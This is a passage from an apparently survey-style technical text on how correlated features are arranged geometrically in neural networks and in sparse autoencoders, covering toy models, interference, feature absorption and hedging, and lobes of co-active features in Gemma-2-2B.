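Elhage and colleagues began with independent features, each of which took a random strength between 0 and 1 when active. When features fired often, the network represented about as many as it had dimensions and did not represent the rest. When they fired rarely, it stored extra features in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. These shapes work for rare features because such features usually fire alone, and the ReLU and a small negative bias can then remove their effect on the others. Interference becomes a problem when several fire at once. Shi and colleagues point out that if three features 120 degrees apart fire equally, their vectors cancel, and the middle layer is in the same state as if nothing had fired.

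The correlation experiments used groups of features. In a correlated group, all features were on or off together, though each had its own random strength. In an anti-correlated group, at most one feature could be on at a time.

Elhage and colleagues report that, roughly, the network placed correlated features at right angles when it had enough room and as close together as possible when it had less. With even less room, it merged a pair of features and stored only $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are their strengths. This is the pair's first principal component, the direction along which the two strengths vary most.

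In a larger network with two correlated groups, the directions within each group were nearly orthogonal, although the network as a whole was in superposition. In another experiment, two groups of three features shared three dimensions. After training, the six features tended to form an octahedron, with each feature opposite a member of the other group. The three features in each group, which fired together, were therefore at right angles to one another.

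When the features fired very rarely, three correlated pairs in two dimensions instead formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Neighbours in a regular hexagon are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5, as in the first worked case. As the features fired more often, each pair gradually merged into one direction.

Using an extra dimension to keep these features at right angles was worthwhile partly because they fired at the same times but with different strengths. When such features are rare, two members of a group have a correlation of about 0.75, and an eighth of their combined variance lies in the difference between them. Merging them into one direction loses that eighth, but would lose nothing if their strengths also matched.

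Anti-correlated features tended to have opposing directions, so they interfered negatively with each other. The ReLU can remove this interference without losing anything, because the features are never on together. Coffee and tea also never appeared together in the word table, but they had identical vectors because they shared neighbours. Features in an anti-correlated group share no neighbours outside the group, so nothing makes their directions similar.

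### Ten thousand words of Wikipedia

Real features don't come in tidy groups. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the small autoencoder but took the correlations from text. It used the 10,000 most frequent non-function words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input is a list of ones and zeros marking which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This "bag of words" discards word order and repetition. The autoencoder was trained on about 1.6 million such inputs. Each word is a feature, so the features are still known, but they fire together as often as the words occur together in Wikipedia.

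When many words share topics, a few underlying patterns account for much of the variation in the inputs. Without the ReLU, the best the autoencoder can do is to keep the $m$ strongest principal components and discard the rest. Suppose the features vary along no more than $m$ independent patterns in total. The reconstruction is then perfect, and for features measured from their averages, the interference on feature $i$ is

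$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j = \big(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\big) f_i.$$

A feature with a squared length of 0.3 gets 30% of its reading from itself and 70% from features that vary with it. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The second worked case is the simplest example, with a squared length of 0.5 and one partner. They say a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover it to within a set tolerance. In non-linear superposition, recovering the feature that accurately requires a decoder with a non-linearity such as a ReLU.

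The first test varied the size of the middle layer, using 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, like months, so that neighbours often fired together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. Neighbours on an evenly spaced circle of 12 are 30 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.87. With six to ten dimensions, the network instead placed the features in opposite pairs. Six pairs fit into six dimensions at right angles to one another, so neighbours in the cycle no longer needed to overlap. With 12 dimensions, all the features were orthogonal. The features fired together equally often throughout, so the change in angle came entirely from the number of dimensions.

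Weight decay, a common penalty in language model training that shrinks all weights towards zero, also favours overlap. A network that keeps features apart and filters the interference needs a squared length of about 1 for each feature it represents, or about $d$ in total for $d$ features. A network that projects the data onto $m$ shared patterns needs only $m$. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the total squared length can be up to ten times smaller. In the two-feature example, it is 1 for the shared direction and 2 for separate directions.

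The Wikipedia networks fit this pattern. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by topic, such as sports or proper names. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they grew stronger again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The evidence is two-dimensional plots of the word vectors, which can exaggerate clusters, though three plotting methods gave similar pictures.

The months again formed a circle, this time in a network with a ReLU and 1,000 dimensions. January shares stretches of text with February and December more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the inputs alone gives a circle. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The months were therefore in linear superposition, even though the network had a ReLU.

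When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its reading is 0.2 instead of 1. Through the overlap, words such as "December" add much of the rest when they are also present. In 81% of the held-out inputs that contain "Christmas", its reading is closer to 1 than when the word appears alone. If all the months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so a text that lists every month does not produce a false reading for "Christmas".

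"Beatles" depends on its context even more. The word and the band members' surnames have an $R^2$ near zero in isolation but above 0.5 in real text. When the usual context occurs without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false reading, so a feature can benefit from constructive interference and still need this filter.

A feature's frequency also affects its geometry. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, with an $R^2$ of 0.5 as the threshold. As Prieto and colleagues widened the middle layer, the months moved to right angles with each other, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in numerical order. Two groups with similar cyclic or ordered correlations can therefore have different geometries in the same network.

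Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, still clustered by topic. Their directions were close to those of related words, but the network stored too little information to recover whether they were present. Grouping features by direction can therefore show a feature's topic without showing how well the network represents it.

### The rest of the correlation matrix

The angle between two features also depends on how each correlates with all the others. A linear autoencoder can show this exactly. One example has five features, each on half the time. A and B fire independently. C is always on when both A and B are, always off when neither is, and on half the time when just one is. D and E are independent of the other three, and are both on or both off three quarters of the time. A and B have a correlation of 0, while A and C, B and C, and D and E each have a correlation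 of 0.5.

The strongest pattern in these data is A, B and C rising and falling together, which has 1.71 times the variance of a single feature. The second strongest is D and E rising and falling together, which has 1.5 times the variance of a single feature. A linear autoencoder with two dimensions keeps these two patterns. The cosine between A and B changes as dimensions are added.

| Dimensions | Cosine between A and B |
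|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0 |

With two dimensions, A and B have identical vectors, although they fire together no more often than chance predicts. Like coffee and tea, they share a context, which here is C. If C fired independently of them, nothing in the data would favour aligning their vectors. A third dimension stores the difference between A and B, which turns their vectors more than 90 degrees apart. The angle matches their correlation of zero only with five dimensions.

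The circle of months in Karkada and colleagues' word embeddings relied on the same effect, with other seasonal words as the shared context. Prieto and colleagues did not test whether their autoencoder's circle also remains without the co-occurrences between months. But the autoencoder's inputs contain the same kind of seasonal words, and "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with.

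If the whole pattern of correlations shapes the geometry, networks trained separately on the same data should develop similar arrangements when that pattern is strong. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small linear networks trained to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. They trained ten networks per condition from different random starting points, computed the cosine between every two class directions in each network, and correlated these cosines for every pair of networks. In the "paired" condition, each input for one class fired together with an input for a partner class. In the "global" condition, all classes lay on a cycle and nearby ones tended to fire together.

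| Inputs | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 classes in 10 | 90 classes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When inputs were correlated in pairs, the two features that fired together were at right angles. The pairing did not constrain the other angles, so the networks agreed only a little more than with uncorrelated inputs. Global correlations fixed the order of the classes around the cycle, and separate networks became nearly identical up to rotation. The agreement scores measure how similar the networks are to each other, not how close co-active features are.

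The agreement extends to larger networks trained on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four standard image collections. The cosines between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across separate training runs, and the direction for "cat" lay closer to the one for "dog" than to those of less similar classes. Each picture has only one label, so "cat" and "dog" are never both correct. Their directions are close because pictures of cats and dogs share visual features.

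With enough dimensions, correlation may hardly affect the angles between features. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a simplified model of next-word prediction on three to seven yes-or-no concepts, with as many dimensions as concepts. The concepts came out nearly orthogonal whatever their statistical dependence, but that dependence was modest. Given the concepts it depended on, each concept was on with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so no two concepts came close to always firing together. They explain the result through prediction rather than reconstruction. Predicting the next word well requires long vectors for each concept and small dot products between different concepts, so the cosines between concepts must be small.

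Two features that often fire together can thus end up at right angles, at a moderate angle or in the same direction, depending on the number of dimensions, weight decay, and how the two correlate with everything else the network stores. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey and add the training objective as a factor. They cite work by Scherlis and colleagues in which a network with a different loss put many features into one large overlapping block, while the ReLU networks formed small separate shapes.

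### Circles and maps without co-activation

Some orderly arrangements do not depend on which features fire together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to output the compass direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than chance predicts. The network still arranged the cities as a map. A linear formula fitted to some cities' vectors predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Two neighbouring cities lie in the same direction from most other places, so the network has to output the same direction for both.

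They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a city's latitude, and a linear formula can recover it. Presence-coding features form clusters and circles only if the data are correlated and the network has fewer dimensions than features. Value-coding features form maps and circles whenever the underlying values have those shapes, with or without superposition.

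Ablation confirmed that the city network uses its coordinates. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22.4%. A network that added whole numbers modulo 113 (where counting restarts at zero after 112) gave a similar result. It stored the numbers as sines and cosines, which form circles. Accuracy was 94.0% with only the sine and cosine directions and 3.1% without them.

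Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether the arrangement matches the features' co-activations. For the months in a language model, a match would not settle the question. Neighbouring months occur together, but a model also has to answer questions like which month comes five months after November, and Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that circular representations make this arithmetic efficient. The circle could come from the co-occurrences, the arithmetic or both. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the circle.

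### Where small networks differ from language models

An autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input. "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", but no later layer combines the two to predict a word or choose an answer. These networks therefore contain no circuits like the one for verb agreement, and the angles between their features cannot show whether aligned features work together in a larger computation. Prieto and colleagues found topic clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared in the text, which is still a reconstruction task.

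Tied weights are another simplification. In a tied network, the same vector writes and reads a feature, so the angle between two feature vectors determines how much the features interfere. If different vectors write and read a feature, the angle between the writing vectors no longer determines the interference. Suppose A and B are written along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.436)$, which have a cosine of 0.9. Reading A with the vector $(1, -2.065)$ gives 1 for A and 0 for B, so B does not interfere with the reading of A even though their directions are close. But this reading vector is 2.3 times as long as A's writing vector, which can magnify noise and the effects of other features. Prieto and colleagues leave untied autoencoders to future work.

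Knowing the features also removes the hardest part of the problem, which in a language model is estimating them. Researchers usually do this with an SAE, and its training can change both when a feature fires and the direction it points in. Some properties may not have a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves or take up several dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their networks to real ones.

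When feature directions overlap, the weights between layers can connect two features that have no useful relation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these connections interference weights. They add a difficulty for circuit discovery that reconstruction experiments don't capture. The paper describes them as a central obstacle to moving from attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one example, to an account of its circuits that holds across many inputs.

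## How sparse autoencoder training affects which features fire and where they point

Researchers usually use an SAE to measure co-activation and proximity in a language model, so both measurements depend partly on how the SAE works and what its training rewards. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can give different co-activation counts and cosines.

How often features fire together depends partly on the SAE's settings. If an SAE has 16,384 features and exactly 40 fire on each token, the average pair fires together on about six tokens per million, whatever the model or the text. If 80 fire instead, that average roughly quadruples. Training determines which pairs fire together more often than average and the angles between their directions.

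### Effective interference

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine co-activation and proximity in one quantity. Two features with overlapping directions interfere only on tokens where both fire, and they interfere more when they fire strongly. The effective interference of features A and B is therefore their overlap times their co-activation frequency times their joint magnitude:

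$$I_{AB} = \underbrace{\cos(d_A, d_B)}_{\text{overlap}} \times \underbrace{P(\text{both fire})}_{\text{frequency}} \times \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f_A f_B \mid \text{both fire}]}_{\text{joint magnitude}}.$$

The joint magnitude is the average product of the two features' strengths on tokens where both fire. Three invented pairs show how the factors trade off.

| Overlap | Co-activation frequency | Joint magnitude | Effective interference |
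|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | any | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.04 |

Ranking the pairs by cosine similarity would put the one with an overlap of 0.6 first, although its features never fire together and so never interfere. The other two pairs interfere equally. The features in one are almost at right angles but fire together on a fifth of all tokens, while those in the other overlap much more but fire together on one token in a hundred.

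Adding up the interference of all pairs shows how much it matters to the SAE as a whole. The average squared length of the reconstruction, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy, equals the sum of the features' separate contributions plus twice the total effective interference of all pairs. They call positive interference constructive because it lengthens the reconstruction, and negative interference destructive because it shortens it. (In the small networks, "constructive" meant that the interference helped to recover a feature.) The sign doesn't show whether the reconstruction is accurate or whether the model uses the features.

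### Why features that fire together move towards right angles

The pressure on the angles is easiest to see in a very restricted SAE. In this SAE, each feature has one vector for both reading and writing (tied), every vector has length one (normalised), and there is no bias to offset a reading.

Suppose the unit vectors $d_A$ and $d_B$ for features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.25, and the model's activation is $2d_A + 2d_B$. The SAE's reading for A is the dot product of the activation with $d_A$, which is $2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 2.5$, and its reading for B is the same. The reconstruction is then $2.5d_A + 2.5d_B$, which is 25% too long. The SAE can't scale the readings down, because the vectors have a fixed length and there is no offset to subtract. It can remove the error only by turning the vectors until they are orthogonal.

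Costa and Tolooshams calculate how far one training step turns them. For a small step of size $\eta$ on a token where only A and B fire, the cosine $\rho$ changes to approximately

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho - 2\eta\rho\,\lVert f_A d_A - f_B d_B \rVert^2.$$

In the example, the squared length is 9.375, so a step of 0.001 lowers the cosine from 0.25 to about 0.245. By the same formula, a negative cosine rises towards zero.

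If feature A fires without feature B, B's vector plays no part in the reconstruction, so training on that token doesn't separate the two vectors. Features that never fire together can therefore keep a large overlap. Costa and Tolooshams call this separation local orthogonalisation because it acts on features that fire together and not on the whole dictionary.

With more than two active features, the unwanted contributions to A's reading have to cancel:

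$$\sum_{j \neq A} \cos(d_A, d_j)\, f_j = 0.$$

Positive and negative overlaps could achieve this for one set of strengths. If the strengths vary enough from token to token, only directions at right angles achieve it for all of them. The calculation assumes that the set of active features stays fixed and that their strengths are nearly the best possible for that set.

Relaxing any of the three restrictions can allow the overlap to remain. The first way is to allow a bias. In the example, a bias of −0.5 lowers A's reading from 2.5 to 2. But the bias is the same on every token. If B fires on only half of the tokens where A fires, A's reading is 0.25 too high on average. A bias of −0.25 corrects that average and leaves the reading 0.25 too high when B fires and 0.25 too low when it doesn't.

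Letting the encoder vector differ in length from the decoder vector can also correct the reading. Costa and Tolooshams call this encoder gain. Here a gain of 0.8 works, since $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$. The gain scales both A's own signal and the interference, so it too is exact only when the ratio between them stays the same.

A separate encoder is the most flexible option. It can detect A without picking up B even if their decoder vectors are close, as in the earlier example with different reading and writing vectors. But A's encoder vector has to work for every combination of features that fires alongside A, and no single direction is ideal for all of them.

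### Results on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a larger model from the same family as the one in the verb-agreement study. They compared four common SAE designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The first three differ in how they choose the active features. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from its first 512 features alone, and then from progressively larger sets. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on 200 million tokens, with a target of about 40 active features per token.

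During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose, while squared effective interference peaked and then fell, so the SAEs were reducing overlap selectively. In the tied SAE without bias or gain, the pairs that fired together most often and most strongly had cosines near zero or slightly negative. When the SAE had a bias, a gain or a separate encoder, some of these pairs had clearly positive cosines.

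The relation between proximity and co-activation thus depended on the SAE's architecture, even though the activations came from the same layer of the same model. With a separate encoder, pairs with high co-activation tended to have positive decoder cosines. The dot products between one feature's encoder vector and the other's decoder vector stayed near zero, as the theory predicts.

In SAEs with separate encoders, constructive and destructive interference together amounted to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy, and 15–25% remained after the two partly cancelled. They cancelled more fully in the tied versions, so a small net interference could hide many strong interactions.

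The less restricted SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately. The tied versions left 10.0–12.6% of the variance unexplained, depending on the design. Adding a bias reduced this to 8.5–9.1%, and using a separate encoder reduced it to 8.3–8.8%. This favours the less restricted SAEs as descriptions of the activations, but it doesn't show that their angles are the model's own, since a more flexible SAE can fit better for other reasons.

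Public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, which other researchers had trained with separate encoders, showed the same pattern, generally with more interference. So did SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Most of the controlled comparisons used a single random seed. Costa and Tolooshams repeated the measurements of overlap during training with three seeds and got similar totals each time, but the individual features differed. About 25% of JumpReLU features had a counterpart in another run with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 3% of Matryoshka features. A list of close pairs from one SAE may therefore not be reproducible, even if the overall statistics are.

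### Splitting and absorption

Training can also change what each feature stands for. In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Together they cover "starts with L", but they fire on different tokens, so counting how often features fire on the same token would not pair them.

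Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model has a feature that appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector has a component in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as in the main feature's vector. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

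Chanin and colleagues checked this by asking the model for the word's first letter while ablating features. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's vector, ablating what remained had no significant effect. On this word, the "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" feature would otherwise supply.

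The sparsity penalty causes a general feature to stop firing on some tokens where it applies. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and both have strength 1. Two separate SAE features need a total strength of 2 to rebuild the activation. A single feature that points midway between the two directions needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its penalty is smaller. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use this combined feature for "short" and the general feature for other tokens that start with S, with no loss of accuracy.

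This stops units from firing together even though their underlying concepts occur together. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data in which a parent feature fired on 25% of inputs and its child fired on 5%, always alongside the parent. In the resulting SAE, the parent's unit did not fire when the child was present, and the child's unit pointed along the sum of the parent and child directions. The effect on the measures of co-activation and proximity, per 1,000 inputs, is as follows.

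| | Parent fires | Child fires | Both fire | Jaccard | Phi | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying features | 250 | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| SAE units | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.71 |

Because of absorption, the SAE units never fire together and point in similar directions, even though the underlying features they represent fire together and are orthogonal. An investigator who saw only the SAE might conclude that the units represent two alternatives, like coffee and tea, when one concept always accompanies the other.

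Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the width or the number of active features did not remove it. When the features in the artificial data fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them, so the absorption came from the hierarchy among features.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general result for an ideal version of the standard SAE, one that uses the best possible feature strengths instead of computing them with an encoder. At a local optimum, no feature fires only on inputs where another is active, unless the two have the same direction. In Dorrell's example, every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary can't have one feature for labradors and another, with a different direction, for all dogs. It can instead have a feature for each breed (splitting),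 or one for labradors and one for all other dogs (absorption).

To test the result, Dorrell examined a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small on the kind of web text used to train it. The 3,700 features that fired often enough to include form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none of those pairs violated the condition. On French and German Wikipedia and on code, some pairs did. For example, a feature for French loan words fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for words meaning "as" or "like" fired. Co-activations that training had removed from familiar text can therefore reappear on unfamiliar text, so the choice of text affects which kinds of pairs an investigator finds.

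In principle, features can keep splitting until each data point has its own. If the SAE can have as many features as there are data points, this is one of the best solutions, because using one well-aligned vector always gives a lower sparsity penalty than using two. No two features would then ever fire together, however many concepts the model combined on each token. Real SAEs are far from this limit, but the sparsity penalty pushes them towards it as they grow.

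The rule that strengths can't be negative produces another artificial pattern, because the SAE needs two opposite decoder vectors to represent a quantity that varies in both directions around a typical value. For data that vary along a single line, Dorrell shows that the best SAE uses two such features if the quantity is active more than half the time, and one if it is active less often. Other researchers had found opposite pairs in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when they used an SAE that allowed negative strengths. The two features in such a pair represent the same variable, even though they do not fire together and their decoder vectors have a cosine of −1.

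### Hedging

Absorption happens when an SAE has room for both the general and the specific feature. If it has room for only one, it makes a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named feature hedging. They found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated features together.

Their simplest experiment used two underlying features at right angles and an SAE with a single unit. When the features fired independently, the unit's direction matched the more frequent feature. When the second feature fired only alongside the first, on a fifth of the inputs where the first fired, the unit's direction also included the second feature, at about a quarter of the first's weight.

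This mixture reduces the reconstruction error. If the unit leaves out the second feature, the average squared error in that feature's direction is 0.20 per input on which the first feature fires. If the unit always adds 0.2 of the second feature, the reconstruction is slightly worse when the first fires alone but better when both fire, and the average falls to 0.16. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixture, because mixing doesn't make the unit fire more often.

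The sign of the correlation affected what the unit learned. When the second feature was less likely to fire alongside the first, the unit included a negative component of the second. When the two were positively correlated but each could also fire alone, the unit mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. An SAE with two units recovered both features correctly in each case.

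Hedging affects proximity as well as co-activation. If an SAE merges two features into one unit, an investigator can't measure how often they fire together or the angle between them. Hedging can also bring other units closer together. Suppose two units are at right angles, and each picks up a quarter-strength component of the same missing feature because it tends to fire alongside that feature. Their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.06, which is larger than the typical cosine between random directions in a model like GPT-2 small.

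To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, added 64 new features to each, and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, their decoder vectors should have lost those parts. The old vectors did shift more along the new features' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

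In a separate case, a single feature was added to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature whose direction lost the largest component along the new one responded to "rel", an attribute web pages use mainly for such links.

A wider SAE has less hedging but more absorption, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs have a similar tradeoff. Their small inner sets must reconstruct the activation on their own, which discourages absorption, but they also hedge more, as narrow SAEs do. Giving the inner sets less weight improved most of the scores that Chanin and colleagues measured, but they found that one weight could not always cancel both errors for every feature.

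### Choosing features one at a time

Changing how an SAE's encoder selects features can also keep similar ones from activating together. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. The encoder selects the feature that best matches the activation and subtracts that feature's contribution, then repeats both steps on the remainder for a set number of rounds.

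After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the feature just chosen, so a second feature with nearly the same direction matches little of it. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.9 and the activation is $d_A + d_B$. Each feature's dot product with the activation is 1.9. If the encoder picks A, the remainder is $d_B - 0.9d_A$, and B's dot product with it is only 0.19. Although A and B contributed equally, the SAE gives them strengths of 1.9 and 0.19, and it may reach its step limit before it selects B at all.

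In pretrained vision models, matching-pursuit SAEs learned dictionaries with more overlap overall than those of standard SAEs, but the features they selected together overlapped less. Costa, Fel and colleagues measured this with the Babel score, which is the largest total overlap between any one feature and a group of others. The matching-pursuit SAEs also explained more of the activations' variance for a given number of active features. Close features in such a dictionary are often alternatives, as nearby words in a word embedding are, but the selection rule favours this whether or not the model treats them as alternatives.

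The matching-pursuit SAE was designed to capture hierarchy among concepts. In one test with artificial data, 20 concepts formed a two-level tree, and children of the same parent had somewhat similar directions. Two standard SAE designs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but gave siblings negative cosine similarities. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings when that similarity was low or moderate. As the similarity increased, it recovered both less accurately, and eventually it preserved the separation between parents and children but not the similarity between siblings.

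Costa, Fel and colleagues present the SAE as a tool for studying this kind of structure, not as a generally better design. It chooses features greedily, so an early mistake affects every later step. Their main experiments used image models or models that combine images with text, and their results for language are only preliminary.

### How much co-activation a recovery guarantee allows

Mathematicians can prove that an SAE recovers the underlying features under some conditions, and one of these limits co-activation directly. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a list of $n$. For every ordered pair of features, they take the share of one feature's tokens on which the other also fires. The largest such share must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$:

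$$\max_{i \neq j} \frac{\text{tokens on which } i \text{ and } j \text{ both fire}}{\text{tokens on which } i \text{ fires}} \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The theorem also requires that only a small, bounded number of features are active at once, that features are reasonably strong when they fire, and that their directions are nearly at right angles. Any other set of features that meets the conditions and explains the same data must then be almost the same, apart from order, scale and splitting. For example, "starts with L" can split into a lowercase and an uppercase feature.

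The limit tightens as the number of features grows, from 6.25% for 256 features to about 0.8% for 16,384 and 0.1% for a million. In the worked example of co-activation with 1,000 tokens, A and B fired together on half of A's tokens. A parent feature fires every time its child does, so the two fire together on 100% of the child's tokens. A single pair above the limit breaks the condition for the whole list.

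Chen and colleagues tested the limit with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, three active per input, and an SAE with 2,048 units. Recovery fell sharply as the largest share approached 6.25%. Many units closely matched a true feature below that level, but the clear group of good matches disappeared once the share reached it.

The proof covers a simplified version of the paper's own training method, which adjusts each unit's bias to control how often it fires. Standard SAEs may still recover some features above the limit, since the theorem shows only that its conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary. But an investigator would group strongly co-active features first, and the theorem does not guarantee that the SAE has correctly identified either feature in such a pair.

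### Units that match a feature but never fire for it

When researchers know the true features, they often count one as recovered if some SAE unit's decoder vector is close to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such units also play the feature's causal role. Bal used a small network that compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well, then trained two 128-unit SAEs on its activations, one with four active units per input and a deliberately worse one with 13.

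For each of the 22 features, Bal found the unit with the closest decoder vector, then presented the feature alone and ablated the unit. In the better SAE, the closest unit passed the recovery threshold of 0.90 cosine for all 22 features, but two of these units never fired when their feature was present. In the worse SAE, 17 of the 22 closest units never fired. Ablating a unit that isn't firing changes nothing, so the measured causal effect of these units was zero.

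Many of the 17 were probably poor matches to begin with. The paper's abstract describes all of these cases as features that had passed the threshold, but the results section mentions only one of the 17 above it, at 0.92, and the SAE's average recovery rate was 11%. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that made the results repeatable. In the worse SAE, 18 of the 22 features then passed the threshold, and three of the matching units never fired. The better SAE again had two such units.

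All five silent units in the second run resulted from the network storing some features in opposite pairs, as the small networks did when features were rare. The SAE gave each pair one unit, which pointed along one feature and directly away from the other, so it could fire for only one. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when matching units to features, so the unit counted as a nearly perfect match for both. In the better SAE, the two unsigned cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. Requiring a positive cosine would have excluded the matches between these units and the features on which they stayed silent.

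The silent units could still affect the output. When Bal set one to a negative strength, which the encoder can't produce, the missing feature's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A direction can thus be useful for steering a model even if its unit is useless for detecting the feature. Proximity depends on the decoder vector and co-activation on the encoder, and this unit was linked to the feature only through its decoder vector.

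Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and eight example prompts for each. The concepts' true directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, but for one of them the matching unit never fired. One unit was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could reflect a flaw in the SAE or in the estimated directions.

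The evidence from the small network is precise but narrow. It covers 22 features and two SAEs, with one random seed for each SAE in the repeatable run. Bal tested features one at a time, so the audit does not cover how units interact when several features are present.

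## Measurements in language models: how far co-activation and proximity agree

SAE training can distort both measures, but they might still agree in the SAEs that researchers use. The strongest evidence that they do comes from Li and colleagues, who compared the two measures across a whole public SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They grouped its features by how often they fired in the same blocks of text, called the groups "lobes" by analogy with the brain, and tested whether features in the same lobe also had similar decoder directions.

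### Lobes of features that fire in the same documents

Li and colleagues tried five measures of co-occurrence: Jaccard similarity, phi, simple matching, Dice and overlap. Simple matching is the share of blocks in which both features fire or neither does. Dice is twice the number of blocks in which both fire, divided by the sum of the two features' totals. Overlap is the number of blocks in which both fire, divided by the rarer feature's total. Three invented pairs of features, each over 1,000 blocks, show how much the choice of measure matters.

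| Measure | Each fires in 100 blocks, 50 of them shared | Each fires in 10 blocks, none shared | One fires in 250 blocks, the other in 50 of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Phi | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

Simple matching gives its highest score to the pair that never fires together, because both features are inactive in almost every block. Overlap gives a perfect score to a specific feature and the general feature that always fires with it. Lobes based on phi matched the geometry best, although all five measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

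Li and colleagues measured the match in two ways. First, they regrouped the features using only the cosines between decoder directions and compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 954 standard deviations above its value for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on a held-out fifth of the features. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy with random directions.

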